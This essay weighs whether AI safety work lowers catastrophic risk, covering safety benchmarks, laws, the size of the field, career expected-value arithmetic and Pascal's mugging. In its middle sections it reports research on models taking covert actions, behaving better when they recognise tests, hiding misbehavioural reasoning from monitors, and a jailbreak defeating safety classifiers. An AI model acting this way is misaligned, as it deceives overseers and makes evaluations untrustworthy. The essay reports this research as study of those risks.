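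Whether this did more harm than good depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can check. If companies would have developed the method anyway, safety researchers may have brought ChatGPT forward by only months. Its earlier release also brought earlier public concern. MIRI thinks ChatGPT made governments more likely to act, so part of MIRI's hope depends on a product that safety research helped to create. The argument about founders is stronger, because a new company adds a competitor and lasts for years. Defenders of these companies reply that the race would have happened without them, and that it is better to have some careful companies near the front.

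The objection applies much less to some kinds of safety work than to others. A method that makes AI more useful may speed up development, but protecting a company's models from theft hardly does. In a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues examined a related problem. They tested dozens of AI models on ordinary tests of ability, combined the results into one score for each model, and checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including those on a widely used test of truthfulness, so a company could improve its results on those benchmarks simply by making its models more capable.

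Not every rising safety score should be treated as progress, but that doesn't mean safety and ability are the same thing. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from being wrong. It checks what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A researcher who improves honesty on such a test is probably achieving something that extra computing power alone would not.

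Safety training can also hide the problem it is supposed to solve. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for thinking about misbehaviour, it learned to leave those thoughts out and went on misbehaving. A company that trained its models this way could easily believe they had improved. But the researchers discovered this in an experiment and warned other developers, which is an example of safety research doing some good.

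### What technical research has achieved

One of the clearest results concerns scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that developers or users did not intend. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two OpenAI models rules against deceiving people or acting covertly, and trained them to reason about those rules before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting important information, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

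| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Covert actions became about 30 times less common. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and did so more often after the training. When the researchers made a model more aware that it might be in a test, it acted covertly less often, and when they made it less aware, it did so more often.

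Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise acts covertly 13% of the time. If it recognises 97% of tests, its measured rate of covert action will be 13% × 3%, or about 0.4%, even though its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't improved. The study doesn't suggest that recognising tests explains the whole improvement, but nobody knows exactly how much of it this explains. The training also left some rare, serious failures.

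Researchers can partly get around this problem by looking inside a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found patterns of activity in the network that were associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns and reran some of the tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so recognising the tests had made the model look better than it was. Anthropic considered this evidence in its safety assessment and decided to release the model. This is an early example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, informing a real decision. The method can miss patterns that researchers don't know how to find, so it is much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out.

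Work against misuse has also had measurable results. In early 2025 Anthropic described classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what a model answers. The company tested its model with 10,000 prompts designed to obtain dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to break the system, and one participant found a single method that defeated all of its protections. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people will always find ways around safeguards inside a model, because the model lacks the context to distinguish a persuasive email for marketing from one for fraud. They would put more effort into defences elsewhere, such as email filters and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials, which can be used alongside safeguards in the model.

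Some of this progress may not last. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its newest model is harder to monitor. The scheming study relied partly on reading the models' written reasoning, which is how researchers noticed that the models recognised tests. If future models do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot read, researchers will need to get much better at interpreting the models' internal workings just to keep the understanding they have now.

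### What laws and company promises have achieved

Policy work has produced new laws in the past few years. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand information, test models, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. In the United States, much of the activity is in individual states, including Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the RAISE Act). The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

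A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to about $1.5 billion under the EU's law, but at most $3 million under New York's, and that is for a repeated violation. A law with small fines may still help if its reporting rules give officials and the public information they would not otherwise have. But a company can honestly publish an inadequate safety plan, so the laws will reduce risk only if someone acts on what companies disclose. The EU's power to withdraw a model comes closest to MIRI's off switch, though it wouldn't stop a company from training or using the model outside the EU.

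Voluntary promises have proved easier to undo. Anthropic had pledged not to continue developing more powerful AI without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A pledge to pause is most needed when companies are competing, although Anthropic's defenders can reasonably say that if one company stops alone, less careful ones will overtake it. The pledge had been among the best-known results of years of work on company policy, so its replacement shows that apparent successes can be reversed quickly. It also strengthens the case for laws that bind every competitor.

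### Why nobody can measure the effect on the risk

None of this evidence shows how much the probability of catastrophe has changed. The scheming study measured how often two models misbehaved in tests. Translating that into a change in probability would require estimating four things on which nobody has good data: how likely a far more capable system is to scheme, whether the same training would work on it, whether companies would use the training, and whether they would have found it without this study.

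Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the cards, but nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model for AI. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked people to review his argument about power-seeking AI, their probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A new method that removed a tenth of the risk would lower it by about 7.7 percentage points on the highest of these estimates and 0.000002 points on the lowest. Estimates can also change with discussion. A group of superforecasters began with a median of 0.3%, and their combined forecast rose to 1% after they debated the arguments.

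Waiting will not settle the question either. If the world reaches 2070 without a catastrophe, safety work may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. Efforts to prevent nuclear war have the same difficulty. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so their leaders could communicate quickly in an emergency. It is easy to explain how the line could prevent a war, but nobody can say by how many percentage points it lowered the risk.

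## How much one person can change the odds

A field can greatly reduce a risk even though almost nobody in it makes a difference individually. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. If one of them had become a dentist instead, the others would have done nearly all the same work, and the chance would still be very close to 10%. Each person's work will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the field is failing. One person's effect depends on how many people already do the work and how much more a larger field would achieve.

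### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted on LessWrong in September 2025. It estimated the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical safety, and about 500 on other work such as policy and advocacy. The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author listed all the organisations they could find, then estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research. The author called the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess.

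Readers mostly thought the total was too low. One said dozens of organisations were missing. Another noticed that the figures for past years had risen since the 2022 count, and suggested the current total might really be 50% to 100% higher, or 1,650 to 2,200 people. 80,000 Hours also suspects an undercount, because the list covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that the total is a few thousand people. Even that is small for a global problem. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

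There seems to be no similar count of the whole field for 2026. In the 2025 analysis, the technical side was growing by about 21% a year and the rest by about 30%. If those rates continued, the total reached roughly 1,400 by September 2026, or 2,100 to 2,800 after correcting for the suspected undercount. That makes 3,000 a reasonable round figure, though perhaps slightly high.

The AI companies do not publish how many people they employ to work on safety. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Its broad definition of safety included protecting users from psychosis.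 xAI did not reply, and the other three companies said the estimate was too low but did not offer a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. If so, any count of safety staff will miss some of the safety work, and the size of the field depends partly on what is counted as safety work.

### A worked example

Suppose the field has 3,000 people, and doubling it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling achieves as much as the last. Finally, suppose a newcomer is as good as the average worker, does work that nobody else would have done, and does no harm. All of these are assumptions. They imply that one more worker lowers the risk by:

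0.01 × log₂(3,001 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.01 ÷ (3,000 × ln 2) ≈ 4.8 in a million

The worker has about a 1 in 208,000 chance of saving all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise saves nobody. That is about 38,000 expected lives, but this is an average, not the number of people the worker will probably save.

Under the same assumptions, the field as a whole has lowered the risk by about 11.6 percentage points, because growing from one worker to 3,000 takes about 11.6 doublings. The last person to join contributed less than a thousandth of a point.

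If the field soon grows to 12,000 people, the newcomer will contribute a much smaller share of the work done before the danger arrives, so their effect will fall to nearly a quarter of the original figure.

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Reduction in risk, per million | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 38,000 |
| The field has 1,100 people | 13 | 105,000 |
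| The field has 10,000 people | 1.4 | 12,000 |
| Doubling the field lowers the risk by 3 percentage points | 14 | 115,000 |
| Doubling the field lowers the risk by 0.1 points | 0.48 | 3,800 |
| There is a 70% chance that someone equally good would have done the job | 1.4 | 12,000 |
| There is a 30% chance that the work does as much harm as it would otherwise do good | 1.9 | 15,000 |
| There is a 60% chance that it does | −0.96 | −7,700 |

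Suppose the field has 10,000 people, doubling it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a new person has a 70% chance of replacing someone else and a 30% chance of doing harm. That person would then save about 140 lives in expectation. With 1,100 people, 3 percentage points per doubling and no replacement or harm, the estimate is about 315,000. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, yet the second estimate is more than 2,000 times the first.

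The effect of a doubling is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Staff lists give some evidence of the field's size, but nobody can measure how much safety work lowers the risk.

Replacement is also more complicated than the table shows. If a newcomer takes a job that an equally good person would have taken, that person may do other useful safety work instead, in which case the newcomer has still contributed something.

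The chance of harm matters differently because it can make the expected effect negative. In the table, this happens when the chance of harm passes 50%. If the possible harm were three times as large as the possible good, the threshold would be 25%.

### What other people have estimated

Jordan Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (2022) calculated the value of a career under several sets of opinions about AI and the future, to see how far those opinions would have to change before the work stopped looking valuable. They would have to change a lot, because someone would need to be confident that the field will have plenty of people, that their own work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably die out soon anyway.

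One commenter pointed out that Taylor had calculated the average effect per worker when he should have estimated the effect of adding one more. Taylor had divided the chance that the whole field would avert a disaster by the number of people in the field. But 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 have, so the second 500 add less than the first. In the worked example above, the average effect per worker is eight times the effect of one more. Taylor accepted the point and added a correction.

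Another commenter thought this was a quibble, because nobody knows the shape of the curve. A brilliant researcher might be unable to make AI safe alone but succeed with an organisation around them, in which case later recruits could add more than earlier ones. That is possible, but it also makes any particular number, including Taylor's, harder to defend.

The most recent estimate of this kind, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), comes from a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing between safety research and earning money to donate. The student tried to make sceptical assumptions, and compared the result with donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which can save a life for about $4,000. The main inputs were:

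- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5% cut in that risk, relative to its current level, for each doubling of all the research done so far
- 3.6 working years before AGI arrives, which count as 1.7 because beginners produce less
- a 30% share of the work that would not have happened otherwise
- 90 billion people at stake, most of them not yet born

The student concluded that a new safety researcher does as much good as someone who donates about $5.1 million a year.

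Some of these inputs have little evidence behind them. The student said that the effect of each doubling was made up and that the 30% was a judgement call. The student's evidence for the 30% was that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, are growing faster than the number of researchers who end up in the field. The student took this as a sign that jobs might otherwise go unfilled. It could equally mean that more people are competing for each place, which would make a newcomer easier to replace.

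The figure of 0.75% was a mistake. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but in May 2026 a member of the group replied that its estimate had been 25%. Changing only that number in the calculation would raise the result to about $170 million a year. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other numbers in it are probably wrong too.

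At least one other result looks wrong. According to the post, lowering the effect of a doubling from 5% to 3% reduces the answer to $1 million a year, but the method it describes should give about $3 million. Most of the $5.1 million depends on future generations. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today would reduce the figure to about $450,000.

The estimate also leaves out the possibility that the work does harm, which one commenter called the biggest omission. The student suggested allowing a 10% chance that safety work raises the risk as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce the estimate by only a fifth. The commenter thought nobody should start a career in AI safety without an explanation of how past work did harm and a plan for avoiding the same mistakes, and that newcomers needed these more than a better estimate.

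At GiveWell's price of $4,000 a life, saving the 38,000 people in the worked example would cost about $150 million, which hardly anyone can donate. Saving 140 would cost about $550,000, which many well-paid software engineers could give over a career. So the example's assumptions can decide whether a person would do more good by working on AI safety or by donating to global health.

In *The contribution of average direct worker in AI risks*, a 19-year-old on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about choosing between a degree in computer science and spending four more years to add dentistry, then donating an extra $80,000 a year. If a few talented people do most of the valuable work on AI risk, an average worker might achieve less than a dentist whose donations pay for someone more talented.

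One person replied that AI safety nonprofits often spend more than $80,000 a year on each employee, so someone very well suited to the work is probably worth more to them than that donation. Another pointed out that the dentist would start earning years later, possibly after the most important period for safety research. Both points are useful, but the first assumes a strong hire, and the student had asked about an average one.

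A third reply said the right figure to compare with a researcher's work was about $5 million a year, not $80,000. But the $5 million figure came from the University of Pennsylvania student's estimate, so it was not independent evidence. The reply also compared donations to different causes, since the $5 million would go to global health charities and the dentist's $80,000 to AI safety. If safety work is as valuable as the student's estimate implies, donations that fund it do far more good per dollar than donations to GiveWell's charities.

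Adding up people's impacts can also count the same achievement twice. If the dentist pays for a researcher who would otherwise have left the field, each can correctly say that the research would not have happened without them, and it makes sense for each to count all of it when deciding what to do. But adding their impacts together gives twice as much research as was actually done.

### The comparison with voting

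Many people vote in large elections even though one vote almost never decides the result. A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated the chance that a single vote would decide it. They used polls to estimate the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory, then multiplied it by the chance that the state would be tied in that case. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest in states such as New Mexico and Virginia, at about 1 in 10 million.

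Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* explains why such a small chance can still be worth taking. A decisive vote affects 300 million people. If electing the better candidate would be worth the equivalent of $100 to each person, the total benefit is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of producing it is worth $500. That is a good return on an hour spent voting, at least for someone who also cares about other people's welfare.

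*A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) quotes a more general argument from Toby Ord. In a simple election whose result is genuinely uncertain, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to matter, but the result also affects more people, so the two effects roughly cancel out. The argument fails when the result is already clear. Gelman similarly thinks it is rational to vote in a close state, but says of states such as Utah and Massachusetts that "maybe it's not worth your time". Likewise, one more person adds very little to safety work if developers are almost certain to solve the problem anyway, or if nobody can.

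In the worked example, a safety worker has a 4.8 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. This is nearly 300 times the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 election, but a career takes far longer than a vote. Over 80,000 working hours, the chance averages about 1 in 17 billion per hour. The case for the career therefore depends on the stakes being much higher than in an election.

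The comparison shows that people can accept a tiny chance of making a difference as a reason to act, at least when acting takes little effort. It is harder to say whether they should do the same when it takes a whole career. The comparison also doesn't make the estimates for AI more reliable. Gelman and colleagues had polls and past elections to work from, and every voter knows which candidate their vote will help. A safety researcher has no comparable data and could unintentionally make things worse.

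80,000 Hours accepts that someone who works on AI risk might achieve very little, when they could have done a great deal of good in a more predictable job. It argues that the world will be better off if some people take that chance, because together they make success more likely. This is a good reason for a society to have safety researchers, but it isn't enough to show that any particular person should become one.

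### Why the average can mislead

The worked example assumes that a newcomer is as productive as the average worker, but most people in a research field are less productive than that. A 1989 study of Norwegian universities, which the University of Pennsylvania student used, found that about 20% of tenured academics produced half of all the research. The less productive half produced about 15%, so its members averaged 30% of the overall mean. If AI safety is similar, someone in the lower half reduces the risk by about 1.4 in a million instead of 4.8, while someone in the top fifth reduces it by about 12 in a million.

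Contributions to AI safety could be even more unequal. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best people achieve up to 100 times as much as the median. If one worker in ten achieves 100 times as much as each of the others, the average is 10.9 times what an ordinary worker achieves. An ordinary worker then reduces the risk by about 0.44 in a million, which saves about 3,500 lives in expectation. An estimate based on the average would be correct for the field as a whole but about eleven times too high for nine workers out of ten.

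Taylor answers that newcomers don't know where they will fall, so they should treat themselves as a random member of the field and use the average. This is right for someone with no information about their own ability. A one in ten chance of being among the best accounts for most of the expected value, even though it probably won't happen.

People usually know something about themselves before they start. A commenter on Taylor's post thought that someone who has published research and can get into a top doctoral programme should expect to achieve much more than someone who hasn't. The student considering dentistry was similarly advised to take advanced machine learning classes and see how easy they were. If employers are good at choosing people, their next hire will also tend to be weaker than their current staff, so the average for current staff is probably too high an estimate for a newcomer,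 even before any test. Taylor agrees that people who discover they are unlikely to be among the best should re-estimate their impact, and that some of them should then change careers.

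## Whether a very small chance of a very large benefit should guide action

One more person in AI safety might have only a few chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. Some people think nobody should plan a career around a chance that small, however much is at stake. They often compare the case for such a career to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit seems to require an absurd choice.

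### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal life in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers tall, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

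The threat is almost certainly a lie, but it is hard to justify putting the chance that it is true low enough to ignore. One standard way of assigning probabilities gives lower ones to hypotheses that take longer to describe. But a few symbols can describe an enormous number of victims, so as the threat gets bigger, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he could not explain to his own satisfaction what was wrong with the reasoning. He also worried that an AI system built to follow that reasoning would pay.

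One reader replied that the stranger might just as easily kill the people after getting the money, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance. With so many lives at stake, even a very slight imbalance determines the result.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will return tomorrow with far more money. Pascal replies that bigger promises are less believable, because the man probably doesn't have 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, which would let him deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true and that the mugger will keep his promise. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers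 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

1,000 quadrillion days × 1 in 10 quadrillion = 100 days

Pascal can't find a mistake in the arithmetic, so he hands over his wallet. A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, involves no magic. Its mugger asks for a pint in a pub and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

Some arguments for reducing existential risk have a similar form. In his 2013 essay on the subject, Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million saves 100 million lives in expectation, even though it almost certainly saves nobody. The objection runs:

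1. One person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny.
2. The work looks better than ordinary charity only because people multiply that chance by an astronomical number of future lives.
3. By the same kind of multiplication, Pascal should hand over his wallet, so it is a bad guide to action.
4. So it gives nobody a good reason to work on existential risk.

### Are the probabilities tiny?

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* argues that people sometimes misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever the probability. It compares work on existential risk to voting, which few people would call a mugging. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which probability you consider. The estimates below for one worker come from the earlier worked example and its most and least favourable combinations of assumptions.

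| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| An existential catastrophe of any kind by 2100 (Ord's estimate) | 1 in 6 |
| Doubling the AI safety field prevents a catastrophe (assumed) | 1 in 100 |
| One more worker prevents one, on favourable assumptions | 1 in 25,000 |
| One more worker prevents one, on middling assumptions | 1 in 208,000 |
| One more worker prevents one, on unfavourable assumptions, after subtracting possible harm | 1 in 58 million |
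| An average vote decides the 2008 US presidential election | 1 in 60 million |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Most published estimates of the risk itself are not tiny. Even the superforecasters who settled on a 1% chance of AI catastrophe gave it a probability high enough that people buy insurance against similar risks. The lowest estimate from the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, 0.00002%, is tiny, but someone who accepts it disagrees with the other reviewers about AI, not about how to treat small probabilities.

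The assumed effect of the whole field is harder to defend. One percentage point would be large enough for any government to care about, but people who think safety work is unnecessary or futile should put the effect much closer to zero.

The reply often fails for one person. A 1 in 208,000 chance is small by most people's standards, and the unfavourable assumptions make it hundreds of times smaller. But 1 in 208,000 is still nearly 50 billion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger, so a rule could easily exclude the mugger's offer without excluding the career. The mugger also chose the size of his promise after hearing Pascal's probability, so that the calculation would favour him. Nobody can choose the number of people on Earth that way, although people who recruit for a cause may be tempted to pick generous estimates of everything else.

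### Counting small probabilities in full

Someone can also accept that the chance is tiny and argue that a large enough benefit makes up for it. Philosophers call this view fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it roughly as the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability, however small, there is some larger benefit that would be better to have at that probability than the guaranteed one.

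Wilkinson's main example is a choice between donating $2,000 to one of two charities. One will certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the very distant future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. If you maximise expected value and add up the value of all lives, you should fund the positronium research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, two prominent defenders of prioritising the far future, consider fanaticism one of the strongest objections to their view, according to a summary of Wilkinson's paper.

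Wilkinson finds the conclusion counterintuitive too, but he distrusts the intuition because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies are a good reason to be careful with intuitions about chances of 1%, but a weaker reason to accept the positronium research, since a person could correct such mistakes and still find it absurd to let someone die for a chance of 1 in 10^100.

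The better argument for fanaticism is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows this with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 99.9% × 99.9%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 with each new offer.

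| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | About 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | About 1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But a person who accepts all 50,000 has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. There are only three ways to respond:

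- Accept every trade. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse some trade, even though the probability falls only slightly and the devil could make the prize as large as he liked. They call this timidity.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

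Timidity has strange consequences, though it may seem the obvious choice. Imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change it so that, if you win, there is a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is clearly an improvement. They then offer to raise the larger number to 100,000 and lower the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and a 0.1% chance of winning but saving no one. A timid person who prefers the original raffle has to reject at least one of the changes, even though, if you win, each would very probably multiply the lives saved by ten and at worst save one fewer.

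The most natural explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit, so past some point additional happy lives hardly matter. But then the value of helping people today depends on how close the total value in the universe already is to that limit. If enough wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might be worth almost nothing. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

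Recklessness has problems beyond the devil's bargain. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any guaranteed finite benefit. This makes fanaticism a poor defence of AI safety in particular. Someone who accepted it would have little reason to settle for preventing a catastrophe on Earth if a stranger project, such as positronium computing, offered even a minute chance of infinite value.

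### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends refusing the mugger more directly, by ignoring any probability below some threshold. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues from the fact that we only live once. Maximising expected value makes sense for someone who faces the same gamble over and over, because the wins and losses will average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with a gamble that pays off once in 10 quadrillion tries.

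Wilkinson accepts that this objection has some force when people choose for their own benefit, but how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people. If enough of them take long shots for the good of others, some of those attempts will succeed. This reply works best when the long shots are independent, because if a thousand researchers all bet on the same theory of AI safety and it is wrong, they all fail.

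Anyone who ignores chances below some threshold also has to choose where to set it. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men do not worry about. A person who used Buffon's threshold could ignore every estimate for one AI safety worker in the table above, but could ignore none of them with a threshold of one in a billion. So a critic who dismisses safety careers on this ground has to defend a fairly high threshold, not just the idea of having one.

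Whether a chance falls below a threshold for being ignored also depends on how you divide up the decision. A 1 in 208,000 chance over a career is only about 1 in 17 billion an hour. If the threshold is one in a billion, a researcher should count the chance when choosing the career but ignore it each morning when deciding whether to go to work. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar problem with outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below it, so ignoring every one of them means ignoring the ten years.

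Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. With a threshold of one in a billion, for example, you would ignore the best outcomes that together have less than a one in a billion chance, and likewise the worst, except to break ties. This avoids the trouble with the ten happy years, because it adds up the probabilities of all the ways those years could go. But it is still a form of timidity, so they reject it.

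### When everyone ignores the same chance

Ignoring small probabilities can have bad results when many people do it. Suppose 10,000 people could each lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, but each ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000, so none of them acts. Together they could have lowered the risk by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. Someone choosing for all 10,000 would not have ignored that chance, because it is far above the threshold.

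The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the far future remains important even if people ignore small probabilities, according to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. The group problem is one reason to agree with her. A person could solve it by applying the threshold to what the group can achieve together, and could still dismiss the mugger's promise. If all 8 billion people alive met muggers like Bostrom's, and each promise had an independent 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being true, the chance that even one was true would be about 1 in 1.25 million. The group could ignore that chance and still work on AI safety.

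It is less clear which group counts. It could be everyone who works on AI safety, everyone who tries to do good, or everyone who will ever live, and a large enough group can raise almost any probability above the threshold. The argument is also a stronger reason for a group to do the work than for one more person to join it, since the others would achieve almost as much without that person.

### Counting only people alive today

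A defender of AI safety work can also argue from the benefit to people alive now, without multiplying a small chance by 10^16 or caring about people who do not exist yet. In the worked example, one career has only a 1 in 208,000 chance of success but saves 38,000 present lives in expectation. Someone who thinks it reasonable to spend money on preventing rare disasters, such as dam failures, already accepts this kind of reasoning.

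But the choice between AI safety and global health then becomes much closer. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to employ a safety researcher, or $8 million over 40 years. At $4,000 a life, the same money would save 2,000 people through GiveWell's recommended charities. To match that, the researcher would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in 4 million.

| Assumptions about the researcher | Expected lives saved, present people only | Compared with 2,000 through global health |
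|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 315,000 | About 160 times as many |
| Middling | 38,000 | 19 times as many |
| Unfavourable | 140 | One fourteenth as many |

If the 10^16 future lives count equally, every figure in the middle column becomes more than a million times larger, and AI safety comes out far ahead even in the last row. People who care only about the present, though, can reasonably rank AI safety above or below global health, depending on what they think a researcher achieves. They also have a reason to prefer global health that the averages don't show, which is that the $8 million would save roughly 2,000 people with considerable confidence, while the researcher will almost certainly save nobody.

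### How much future is there to save?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the astronomical number itself. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) builds on a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and a later version, *High risk, low reward*, develops it further. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise expected value and that future lives count in full, so his conclusion doesn't depend on how anyone resolves the paradoxes about tiny probabilities.

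The simplest model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that the chance of extinction is r in every century, and that nothing has value after extinction. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving the first century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

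Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, and leave the risk in later centuries as it was:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, which is an increase of fr.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value v and the value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r.
3. The gain is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth: fr × v/r = fv.

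In this calculation, the value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving a 2% risk. A higher risk gives people more to remove, but it also leaves them a shorter future to save, because something else will probably kill everyone before long. A reduction of one percentage point is therefore worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth half a century of human existence when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

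Many people who work on existential risk believe that the danger is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In this model, those beliefs can't both be true. If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, preventing extinction this century gains five centuries on average, including this one, while humanity would have to survive about ten million centuries to reach Bostrom's 10^16 lives.

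More generous assumptions about the future raise the value of reducing risk, but mostly when the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5v when it is 20%, where v is the value of this century. If the value of a century stayed constant, even lowering a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five ninths of v.

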